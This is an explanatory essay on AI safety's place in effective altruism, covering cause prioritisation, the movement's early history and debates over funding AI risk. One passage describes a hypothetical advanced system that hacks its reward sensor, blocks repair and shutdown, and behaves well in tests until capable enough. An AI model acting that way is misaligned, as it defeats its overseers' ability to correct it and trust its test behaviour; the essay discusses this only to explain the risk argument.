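# AI safety within the effective altruism movement: its place among other causes, and whom it attracts and repels

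## What effective altruism is and how it chooses causes

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others as much as possible, and then doing it. People also use the name for the community around the project, which includes donors, researchers, student groups, charities and a few large funders. The movement's public focus was at first global poverty. Its members now also work on the treatment of farmed animals, pandemics and, increasingly, AI safety, which covers technical, policy and field-building work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems.

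Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose the name "effective altruism" together on 3 December 2011. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later distinguished two things the name refers to in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), research into how to do the most good with a given unit of resources and the practical use of the results. Neither involves a claim about how much anyone has to give. MacAskill left obligation out on purpose, partly because 80% of the movement leaders who answered a 2015 survey did not want it included, and partly so that people with very different moral theories could take part.

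MacAskill's working assumption is that "good" means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. More exactly, two worlds containing the same finite set of individuals are equally good if the individuals in one can be matched one-to-one with equally well-off individuals in the other. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the person who gets the better life is a compatriot or a stranger, and art and biodiversity have value only to the extent that they make someone's life better. People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much a hen's suffering weighs against a child's, or whether creating new happy lives is a benefit, and much of the disagreement about causes starts with these questions.

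Six organisations have done much to shape the movement:

- GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve lives the most per dollar.
- Giving What We Can promotes a lifetime pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to highly effective charities; Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* puts its community at roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers.
- 80,000 Hours gives research and advice on how to do good with a career.
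- The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences, supports local groups and moderates the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.
- Coefficient Giving, whose name until November 2025 was Open Philanthropy, finds and funds projects in more than a dozen causes; its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the 2025 total at over $1 billion.
- Rethink Priorities does research, for instance on how much different animals suffer, and runs the EA Survey, a recurring voluntary survey of the community.

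### The main causes

A cause area is a broad problem to which people give money or careers. Results are easiest to measure in global health and development. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the largest grant GiveWell has made, $276 million for 92 million insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, at a little over $4,000 per death averted. It counts only 46 million of the nets as additional, since other funders would have paid for some nets anyway, so each additional net costs about $6. These figures are estimates, but GiveWell can check its predictions against data. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that staff analysed a recent national survey and found that earlier net campaigns had cut malaria infections by close to the predicted amount.

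Work on farmed animals often involves pressuring companies. The Humane League and Mercy for Animals lobbied large retailers and fast-food chains until they pledged to stop using eggs from caged hens. MacAskill credits the movement with sparing 360 million hens from cages in 2016 alone, a figure that presumably depends on the companies keeping their pledges.

Members class pandemics and AI as global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of worldwide disaster. Existential risks are the narrower class that would mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Coefficient Giving (2025) wants better detection of and response to outbreaks, because advances in synthetic biology make new bioweapons more likely, and it has given Blueprint Biosecurity money to pass on to other projects. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its grants have supported work on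 alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), control (keeping a system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong) and governance. Neither cause has an equivalent of the Congolese survey, because nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing a catastrophe that has not happened.

The last cause is the movement itself. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2024, writes in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that CEA runs the EA Global conferences and funds and advises hundreds of local groups. One argument for this work is that it brings together people from different causes. For example, Robinson says AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal campaigners how to press AI companies into adopting safety protocols.

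### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

To compare problems as unlike as malaria and factory farming, members of the movement use a test with three factors. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness), Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell developed it around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a product of ratios in late 2014:

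- scale (or importance) = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability (or solvability) = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. For someone choosing a career, the equivalent is the good done per extra person.

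Here is a small example with two diseases. All the numbers are invented.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life lost annually | 1 million | 10 million |
| Present annual spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Scale: healthy years gained per 1% solved | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Neglectedness: cost of a 1% increase in resources | $100,000 | $10 million |
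| Good done per extra dollar | 0.01 healthy years | 0.001 healthy years |

An extra $100,000 raises spending on disease A by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and gains 1,000 healthy years, at $100 each. For disease B, a healthy year costs $1,000. B is ten times as big a problem, but an extra dollar does ten times as much good when spent on A, because B already receives a hundred times as much money.

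The neglectedness factor is based on the idea that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 money. Large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. The pattern does not always hold. Some problems attract no money because nobody can do much about them, and a very small field may achieve more per dollar as it grows.

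Coefficient Giving's work on lead poisoning is an example of how effective altruism chooses causes. About 1 million deaths a year are attributable to lead, about as many as to tuberculosis or malaria. But philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for either disease. There was also evidence that the problem could be reduced. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Twelve philanthropic partners then together committed over $125 million.

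Someone can look up all three numbers for lead, but most comparisons between causes require judgement, and the judgement about scale tends to matter most. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses an imagined dispute to argue that one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another, whereas it takes a very strong claim to make one 100 times more tractable. Rankings therefore depend heavily on how one measures size. A table in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the same score to ending extreme poverty, saving a billion years of healthy life annually and cutting the risk of human extinction by 1%. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and says that they depend heavily on one's values. A reader who thinks the table gives extinction risk too much or too little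 weight can use the same arithmetic and reach a different ranking. 80,000 Hours also admits that the scores can be manipulated, since a narrowly defined problem ("malaria") will usually beat a broad one ("global health").

### Expected value and the long term

Members of the movement use expected value to compare work that has a small chance of a very large result with safer work. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. For the invented disease A, a programme certain to remove 10% of it gains 100,000 healthy years for each year the effect lasts. Research with a 10% chance of removing all of it, and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, has the same expected value. 80,000 Hours gives the two the same score. It concedes that a person who dislikes risk might not value them equally, but considers the method a good approximation.

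A sensible portfolio may therefore contain many projects that fail, just as a venture capitalist backs ten companies hoping that one has huge returns. The weak point is the probability. Trials and surveys provide it for a bed net, but for a risk without precedent people rely on rough estimates, as the movement's own introductory page, *Frequent questions & honest objections*, acknowledges. When the outcome is enormous, a small error in a tiny probability can change the answer a lot.

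Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral concern, or the leading one. Its supporters argue that far more people may live in the future than have ever lived so far. If those lives count, even a slight reduction in the chance of extinction has a vast expected value, and this is one of the main arguments for work on AI safety. Other effective altruists prefer near-term causes, which they value mainly for the sake of people or animals alive now or soon. This division does not quite match the one between AI safety and other causes, because, as Robinson points out, some people who work on catastrophic risks think the benefit to people alive today is reason enough to do so.

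### How the main cause can change

Cause neutrality means choosing a problem by how much good one can do on it, not by prior attachment. The EA Forum's *Cause neutrality* entry gives the example that someone who values everyone's welfare equally should not fund dementia research if it is not the most effective way to help people, even if a relative had dementia. MacAskill treats cause neutrality as a plain consequence of the definition of effective altruism, because someone who aims to do the most good will switch to another problem if work on it would do more.

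Someone who compares the causes, settles on AI and never works on anything else is still cause-neutral, provided that they would have chosen another cause if it had come out ahead. Cause neutrality doesn't require people to stay undecided or spread their donations evenly.

The movement can change its main cause without changing its principles because the inputs to its test change. An extra dollar does less good as a problem receives more funding, and a distant risk comes closer as technology advances. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still covering many others. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that its new effort would go to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It explained that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade and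 that there was still time to exert influence before laws and norms were in place. It said that its values had not changed at all.

That reasoning is sound, but it does not show that any particular change resulted from impartial comparison, and Robinson describes another way a change could happen. The Centre gives weight to the views of people in key roles. If surveys of those people favour existential risk, the organisers may invite more existential risk specialists to the next meeting of leaders, and the next survey will favour it even more strongly.

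A sound argument for prioritizing AI may be little comfort to people who joined the movement because of malaria or factory farms. Some of what they lose is practical. 80,000 Hours kept its old material online but said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI and would set a higher bar for listing such jobs. It accepted that those areas would be more neglected as a result. Someone who shares all of 80,000 Hours' principles and disagrees only about how soon AGI will come may now find little new career advice for their own cause.

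The shift towards AI also led some members to question whether they still belonged. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* was written by someone who is, by their own account, young and new, and who thought the change might well be justified but felt wary because of "the lack of transparency and input". Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked 80,000 Hours to commit to returning to its broader focus if AI progress slowed, so that members with other priorities would know that AI safety was not taking over for good. Two forum comments show that some people felt this way, but not how many. No announcement removes the difficulty that Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours saw in staying open to changing one's mind about causes while pursuing one of them with enough focus to get anywhere.

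Robinson cites a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community in which 42% of respondents had favoured a different cause when they joined. But such surveys mostly reach people who are still in the movement. They largely miss those who disagreed with its changing priorities and left, and those who looked into it once and never came back.

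## How concern about AI entered the movement, 2000 to 2014

Effective altruism formed between about 2007 and 2013 out of groups that had started separately. Philosophers at Oxford wanted people in rich countries to give more to the world's poor, and the founders of GiveWell wanted to know which charities worked. The rationalists, a community of bloggers and their readers, believed that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. People disagree about how that belief spread to the other groups. The usual account is that the movement began with global poverty and took up AI later. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) argues instead that AI was the leaders' priority from the beginning, but that they presented the movement to the public as being about poverty.

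### The founding groups

The Oxford group started from an argument in the philosopher Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence and Morality" (1972). Singer asked readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees they would have to wade in, even if it ruined their clothes. Singer concluded that people must also give up luxuries to save those dying of poverty far away. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, arguments like this one inspired the philosopher Toby Ord to found Giving What We Can. Ord worked out that a charity, the Fred Hollows Foundation, could cure a person of blindness for around £24. A professor who went on living like a student could therefore pay for about 42,000 cures over a lifetime.

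Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. In the first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and another Oxford student, Benjamin Todd, started 80,000 Hours, originally called High Impact Careers.

The rationalists gathered around two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote essays on how to think clearly. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a charity started in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarized the institute's argument as follows. Within 20 to 100 years someone may build an AGI, here meaning a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes,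 and it will act to get the highest score. People will be unable to stop it. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things a machine could pursue, so unless its designers take great care, the AGI will pursue something else and in effect wipe out humanity. Researchers therefore need a theory of "Friendliness", a way to give an AGI a utility function that fits reasonably well with what people want.

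Gleiberman reports that by 2002, before GiveWell existed, the Institute and its allies were using utilitarian calculations to present their goals as the best use of donations, measured in lives saved or improved per dollar.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom linked these ideas to Oxford. He and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists, who hope that technology will let people overcome limits such as ageing and death. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying technological progress could be an enormous loss, because it holds up the settlement of space and the many billions of happy lives that could follow. By the same logic, losing that future altogether would be far worse than any delay. The paper influenced many effective altruists who work on existential risk. Ord later recalled that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. Ord was a researcher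 at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he had the idea for Giving What We Can in 2007, and Bostrom helped make the group's first logo.

Members of these circles met online well before they shared a name. Ord, MacAskill and several future staff of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism posted on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, and many of the same people read LessWrong. According to MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014), the shared name arose when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours wanted to become a charity under one umbrella so that they could hire paid staff. They also wanted a better word than "do-gooder" for the kind of person they were trying to encourage. The names they considered included Rational Altruist Community, Evidence-based Charity Association and High Impact Alliance. GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a while before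 it too adopted "effective altruism".

The rationalists had some claim to the term. Jeff Kaufman's *A Name for a Movement?* quotes a 2007 post in which Yudkowsky told anyone who wanted to be "an effective altruist" to think about the numbers, not just about one struggling, oil-soaked bird. When a commenter on MacAskill's history raised this, Yudkowsky replied that using the phrase once hardly amounted to coining it.

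### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

GiveWell grew out of an informal group of colleagues in finance who looked for good charities and found that the data often did not exist. In 2007 two of them, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, began doing the research full time, with money from the others. A June 2010 post on the GiveWell blog called the risks and upsides of AI "enormous" and said it was unfortunate that many people laughed off the subject. But it also said that the Singularity Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for donors.

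Karnofsky argued the point in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave abnormally. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when anyone would need them, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue.

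In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. His first objection was that a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument for its design, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that cryptographers were still finding mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

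Karnofsky also thought that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. He compared two designs that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An "agent" then carries out the action, while a "tool" only shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it proposes a route but does not drive the car. Since nearly all software worked this way, he expected AGI to do so as well, and he feared that an Institute devoted to building Friendly agents would make a catastrophe more likely. Some people had told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that such reckless developers would not apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

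Karnofsky's last main objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific, since he thought the most likely futures were ones nobody had imagined yet. The scenario depended on a sudden jump to AGI, which he thought unlikely. Specialised AI systems might first change the world so much that any earlier theory would be useless, and he compared some of the Institute's work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Even if the jump came, he argued, the AGI might be friendly anyway, since programmers tend to call software intelligent only when it does what they want.

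Karnofsky had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements, and its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little to prove it. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Supporters often told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation when the stakes were so high. He rejected this use of expected value, and pointed out that the Institute's most prominent figures did too.

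The 90% was a judgement, and Karnofsky said he had no tight argument for it. He doubted that the Institute, with its theory, was making anyone safer, but he agreed that AGI could be dangerous. He was more pessimistic than the Institute about launching a supposedly Friendly AGI, and he called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising cause that GiveWell planned to investigate.

After reading a draft of Karnofsky's critique, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, said that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by the Institute in clear writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was going through comprehensive changes. He and Yudkowsky later published full replies. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's concessions in the Institute's favour. According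 to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* page, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong, a site whose readers included many of the Institute's supporters.

Despite the dispute, staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the renamed MIRI spent a week together in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013 at the first Effective Altruism Summit, where Singer, Tallinn and Karnofsky gave keynotes. That year Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, finished his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which got many members of the movement interested in AI safety.

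### Gleiberman's argument

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's online discussions without taking part. The paper draws on 4,836 public texts, including 1,197 from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia. Gleiberman chose not to interview members, expecting them to be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

Gleiberman's central claim is that the movement's vocabulary let its leaders address two audiences at once. Newcomers who hear that everyone matters equally think of poor people in other countries, while committed members also think of the vast number of people who may live in the future. Gleiberman argues that this shared vocabulary let leaders move recruits from malaria nets to AI in small steps. Gleiberman accepts that the leaders sincerely believed they were doing good, but holds that they treated work on poverty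 as "merely a first step" in winning people over to AI safety and existential risk.

Part of the evidence is biographical. Ord had a long association with Bostrom. Beckstead was already writing about existential risk when he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can in 2010, yet he appeared in the media as someone devoted to ending global poverty. Jason Matheny, who introduced Ord to the health measures used to compare charities, argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the most cost-effective way to save lives. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to arrive concerned about poverty or animals and "often are convinced by the arguments for existential risk mitigation".

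The most damaging item is a 2011 exchange on Felicifia. A high-school student had noticed that High Impact Careers always talked about "lives saved" and never mentioned other things to donate to. A leader of Giving What We Can, writing as "utilitymonster", answered that this was exactly right, and that the organisation should "talk about lives saved with their public face", let its most committed members hear about existential risk, and direct resources there if an excellent opportunity came up. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism was important "only insofar as" it raised visibility and eventually brought more people to existential risk. In 2015 he argued that only "sending money to Africa" could serve as effective altruism's public face.

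These quotations prove that some influential people held such views, but not how many did, because Gleiberman prioritised posts about outreach and communication, where people who think about messaging are bound to be over-represented. Yudkowsky did not run any of the organisations that presented the movement to the public. Utilitymonster helped to lead one, but estimated that only 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk.

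The leaders' interest in AI was public. GiveWell published Karnofsky's conversation with Tallinn, 80,000 Hours had a web page on Bostrom's institute by 2012, and Singer's 2015 book for general readers, *The Most Good You Can Do*, ends with a chapter that covers extinction risk and MIRI. Gleiberman accepts this, and describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". The complaint is about what the leaders emphasized. A person who knew the movement only from Singer's TED talk or from MacAskill's columns for the news site Quartz would have had little reason to look for discussion of AI on LessWrong.

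Some of that emphasis has an innocent explanation. Beckstead was speaking for an organisation whose members promised a tenth of their income "to fight poverty in developing countries", so poverty was the natural subject. Karnofsky also had his audience in mind when he posted his critique on LessWrong and kept it off the GiveWell blog, because he thought everyone who would be interested would see it on LessWrong. But this cannot excuse the advice on Felicifia, since utilitymonster said in the same discussion that High Impact Careers, unlike Giving What We Can, was not specifically about poverty.

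The founders' own accounts do not support the idea of a plan. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that the thought of helping unknown future people had "initially left me cold". That recollection deserves limited weight, as he was promoting a book on longtermism at the time and had written favourably about existential risk ten years earlier. The emails from 2011 are better evidence, although MacAskill chose which ones to print. They show people looking for a word for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". MacAskill says that the group did not intend the Centre for Effective Altruism to have a public presence, so it seems unlikely that they chose the name to attract the public. He also thought "effective altruism" too abstract an idea to catch on.

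The vagueness that Gleiberman finds suspicious also has a simpler explanation. "Do the most good" leads to malaria nets if one assumes that nobody can predictably influence the far future, and to AI safety if one assumes that somebody can, so any honest statement of the idea would leave both open. That does not explain how the founders chose their examples, and people remembered the examples. In 2019 MacAskill acknowledged that many in the general public understood effective altruism quite differently from its members, and called this a misunderstanding, but he and his colleagues had done a good deal to create it.

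Early donations went mostly to fighting poverty. Before 2014 GiveWell funded nothing outside global health and development. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, respondents had given the most to the three charities that GiveWell recommended for 2013, and MIRI came fourth. Of the 813 people who counted themselves members, 71% supported work on poverty and 54% supported at least one of AI risk, existential risk and the far future, though they could pick several causes. The organisers surveyed anyone they could find, and many early recruits came from LessWrong, so the sample may well overstate interest in AI.

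All of these figures are consistent with Gleiberman's argument, which is about leaders and predicts a large base of poverty donors. But 54% is far too many people to be an inner circle. By 2014 anyone involved enough to answer the survey had probably come across the arguments about existential risk, so the remaining divide was between the community and the general public.

Karnofsky is harder for Gleiberman to explain. He ran GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, and in 2012 he told the AI charity's supporters that withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than donating. Gleiberman quotes him telling GiveWell's board in January 2013 that he had never believed evidence was the only path to doing the most good. So GiveWell's insistence on proven charities had been a starting point and he was open to riskier causes, but it does not follow that he had secretly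 settled on AI.

Gleiberman's account therefore holds for part of the Oxford group and for Yudkowsky's circle. Several of the Oxford founders took existential risk seriously before the movement had a name, and at least one leader wanted the public to hear about something else. The evidence does not show that the founders as a whole had chosen AI, or that they saw the poverty work merely as a way to recruit people. It also shows more interest in existential risk generally than in AI, though Gleiberman usually treats the two as one. Still, the popular books and talks did differ from the forum discussions, which helps explain why some later recruits complained that the movement had drawn them in with one cause and steered them towards another.

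## The case for AI as a top cause, 2015 to 2019

Karnofsky advised donors against funding the Singularity Institute in 2012, but in 2016 he made the risks of advanced AI a major priority of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had begun inside GiveWell and is now Coefficient Giving. Its money came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Open Philanthropy could pay for a whole field of research, far beyond what blog readers who accepted the argument for AI could fund with a few thousand dollars each.

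### How Open Philanthropy came to its decision

Karnofsky explained the reversal in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He had first heard the Institute's ideas in 2007 and could follow the basic logic, but he was put off because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that some computer scientists had a strong counterargument and were not bothering to engage. He guessed that they would appeal to the distinction he had drawn himself between tools, which only recommend actions, and agents, which carry them out.

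In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on machine learning. He came to think that their colleagues mostly took no interest in the subject or feared looking unserious, and had no particular argument against it. The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 surprised him more. He had skimmed the book before its release, thought it a clearer version of what the Institute had been arguing for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI system objectives that match what people value. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used the tool argument. Early in 2015, reports from a conference that the non-profit Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico convinced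 him that there was no missing counterargument.

He concluded that no academic field had studied these risks closely enough for its silence to count as much evidence against them. That removed one reason for doubt without showing that the risks were real, and Karnofsky took another year to decide how highly to rank the cause. One worry was that he had arrived too late, since Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, as Open Philanthropy noted in its first review of the subject. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for those grants and hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and Karnofsky decided that far less work was still being done than would be useful.

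### The premises

The argument that persuaded him, and that other organisations in the movement accepted in one form or another, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive this century, perhaps within a few decades.
2. Such AI could cause human extinction, or take control of the future away from people permanently.
3. Extra work now would lower the chance of this happening.
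4. Few people are doing that work, so an extra dollar or an extra researcher makes a large difference.
5. Therefore the expected good per dollar is very high.

In 2015, Open Philanthropy staff wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it was plausible that people would develop systems able to do many or even all human cognitive tasks "some time this century". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would lead to an estimate of 1% or more.

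The best survey Karnofsky could find, from 2014, had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He did not trust the survey much, because he thought most people had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long technical conversations with three friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were early in their careers, and he admitted they were not a representative sample. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, was more sceptical and had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some kinds of AI might be centuries away, but found no systematic argument that they were.

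The danger premise comes mostly from Bostrom. A machine far more intelligent than people might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for enough power that nobody could stop it. If its behaviour were incompatible with human wellbeing, the result could be an existential catastrophe. As Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* points out, the machine would not have to be conscious or malicious. Bostrom supported the premise by arguing that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that has more resources and has not been switched off.

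Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave a more concrete example. The AI company DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games by trying to get the highest score. A much more capable system with access to the real world might find that it could maximize its score by tampering with the sensor that records it, then preventing anyone from repairing the sensor or shutting the system down. The system would be doing exactly what its designers had specified. It might also behave well in tests, because it could discover this strategy only once it was sophisticated enough and had enough data about the world.

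Karnofsky did not think such an accident was likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make it important anyway. He also worried about misuse, for example by a dictator or a terrorist who used AI to develop another very powerful technology. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, an essay also from 2016, added a reason that does not depend on extinction. It treats smarter-than-human AI as likely to be better than people at preserving its goals, so whoever influences those goals early may affect how good the future is for as long as the AI lasts.

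Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to think AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that any research done beforehand would be useless. The possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years weakened this objection, because existing methods would have less time to go out of date. He had also come across technical problems that researchers could start on immediately, such as getting systems to learn what people value and to cope with circumstances unlike those they had trained in. Even if the research came to nothing, it would produce a group of people who understood the subject.

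The evidence that the risks were neglected was simpler. Only a few organisations worked on reducing them, most of these had ties to effective altruism, and their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new research non-profit, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of its size focused on the risks.

### What the numbers would have to be

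None of this shows that AI safety is a better use of money than bed nets. That depends on how much the spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the spending would save an expected 800,000 of them, at $1,250 each. If it lowers the chance by only 0.0001 percentage points, it would save an expected 8,000, at $125,000 each.

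GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives the average cost of saving a life for each of four programmes that GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024. The cheapest was vitamin A supplements at $3,500, and the most expensive was bed nets at $5,500. To do equally well with $1 billion, AI safety would have to save between about 182,000 and 286,000 lives.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected present lives saved | Cost per life |
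|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| About 0.0036 points | About 286,000 | $3,500 (GiveWell's cheapest programme) |
| About 0.0023 points | About 182,000 | $5,500 (GiveWell's most expensive programme) |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The break-even reduction is therefore roughly 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 33,000. It is higher if one counts years of life instead of lives, because most of the people GiveWell's programmes save are small children. If a saved child gains 60 years and extinction would take 40 years from the average living person, the break-even is about 0.0045 percentage points.

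Above that level, the argument works without counting future people. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and who believes that $1 billion would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, should prefer AI safety to nets. Below that level, the argument depends on future people. Suppose $1 billion would cut the risk by only 0.0001 points. To match a charity that saves a life for $4,000, it would have to save 250,000 expected lives, so about 250 billion lives must be at stake, some 30 times the present population. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in less than 2,000 years.

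So a longtermist can favour AI safety if they think that humanity will last another 2,000 years if it survives AI, and that preventing the loss of a future life is as good as saving a present one. They don't need to imagine trillions of people in distant galaxies. Many people reject the second assumption because they think nobody is worse off if a person never comes to exist. For them, AI safety is more than 20 times worse than nets on the low estimate.

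Where might an estimate of 0.01 points come from? One can break it down as follows:

reduction in risk = chance that transformative AI arrives × chance that it then causes extinction × share of the risk that the money removes

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, as Karnofsky estimated, and an invented 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, the total risk is 0.5%. Spending $1 billion would have to remove 1/50 of that risk to lower it by 0.01 percentage points, and about 1/170 to break even with GiveWell. With the 1% chance of arrival that Karnofsky held more confidently, the total risk is 0.05%, and breaking even means removing about 1/17 of it. There is some evidence about the chance of arrival, but the share of the risk that $1 billion would remove is close to a guess, and the answer depends on it just as much.

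### Dylan Matthews and Pascal's mugging

The journalist Dylan Matthews attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews praised GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming, but was alarmed by how much of the talk was about AI. Several people said that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews described the movement as very white, very male and full of tech workers, and joked that computer science majors had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

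When Matthews doubted that anyone could do much about AI, people usually answered that his doubt did not matter, because there might be 10<sup>52</sup> people in the future and even a tiny increase in the chance that they would exist was worth more than any amount of poverty relief. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints this part of the article and gives Matthews's reply: "you could use this logic to defend just about anything."

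Matthews supported this with two numbers, in a passage that Scott Alexander quoted in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). If a donation cuts the chance of doom by 10<sup>-17</sup>, it saves 10<sup>35</sup> expected lives. If it cuts the chance by 10<sup>-65</sup>, it saves a ten-trillionth of a life. The whole case depends on which number is closer to the truth, and nobody understands the risk well enough to say.

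Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an enormous benefit. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability you assign to the promise, the stranger can name a benefit large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, although philosophers disagree about what.

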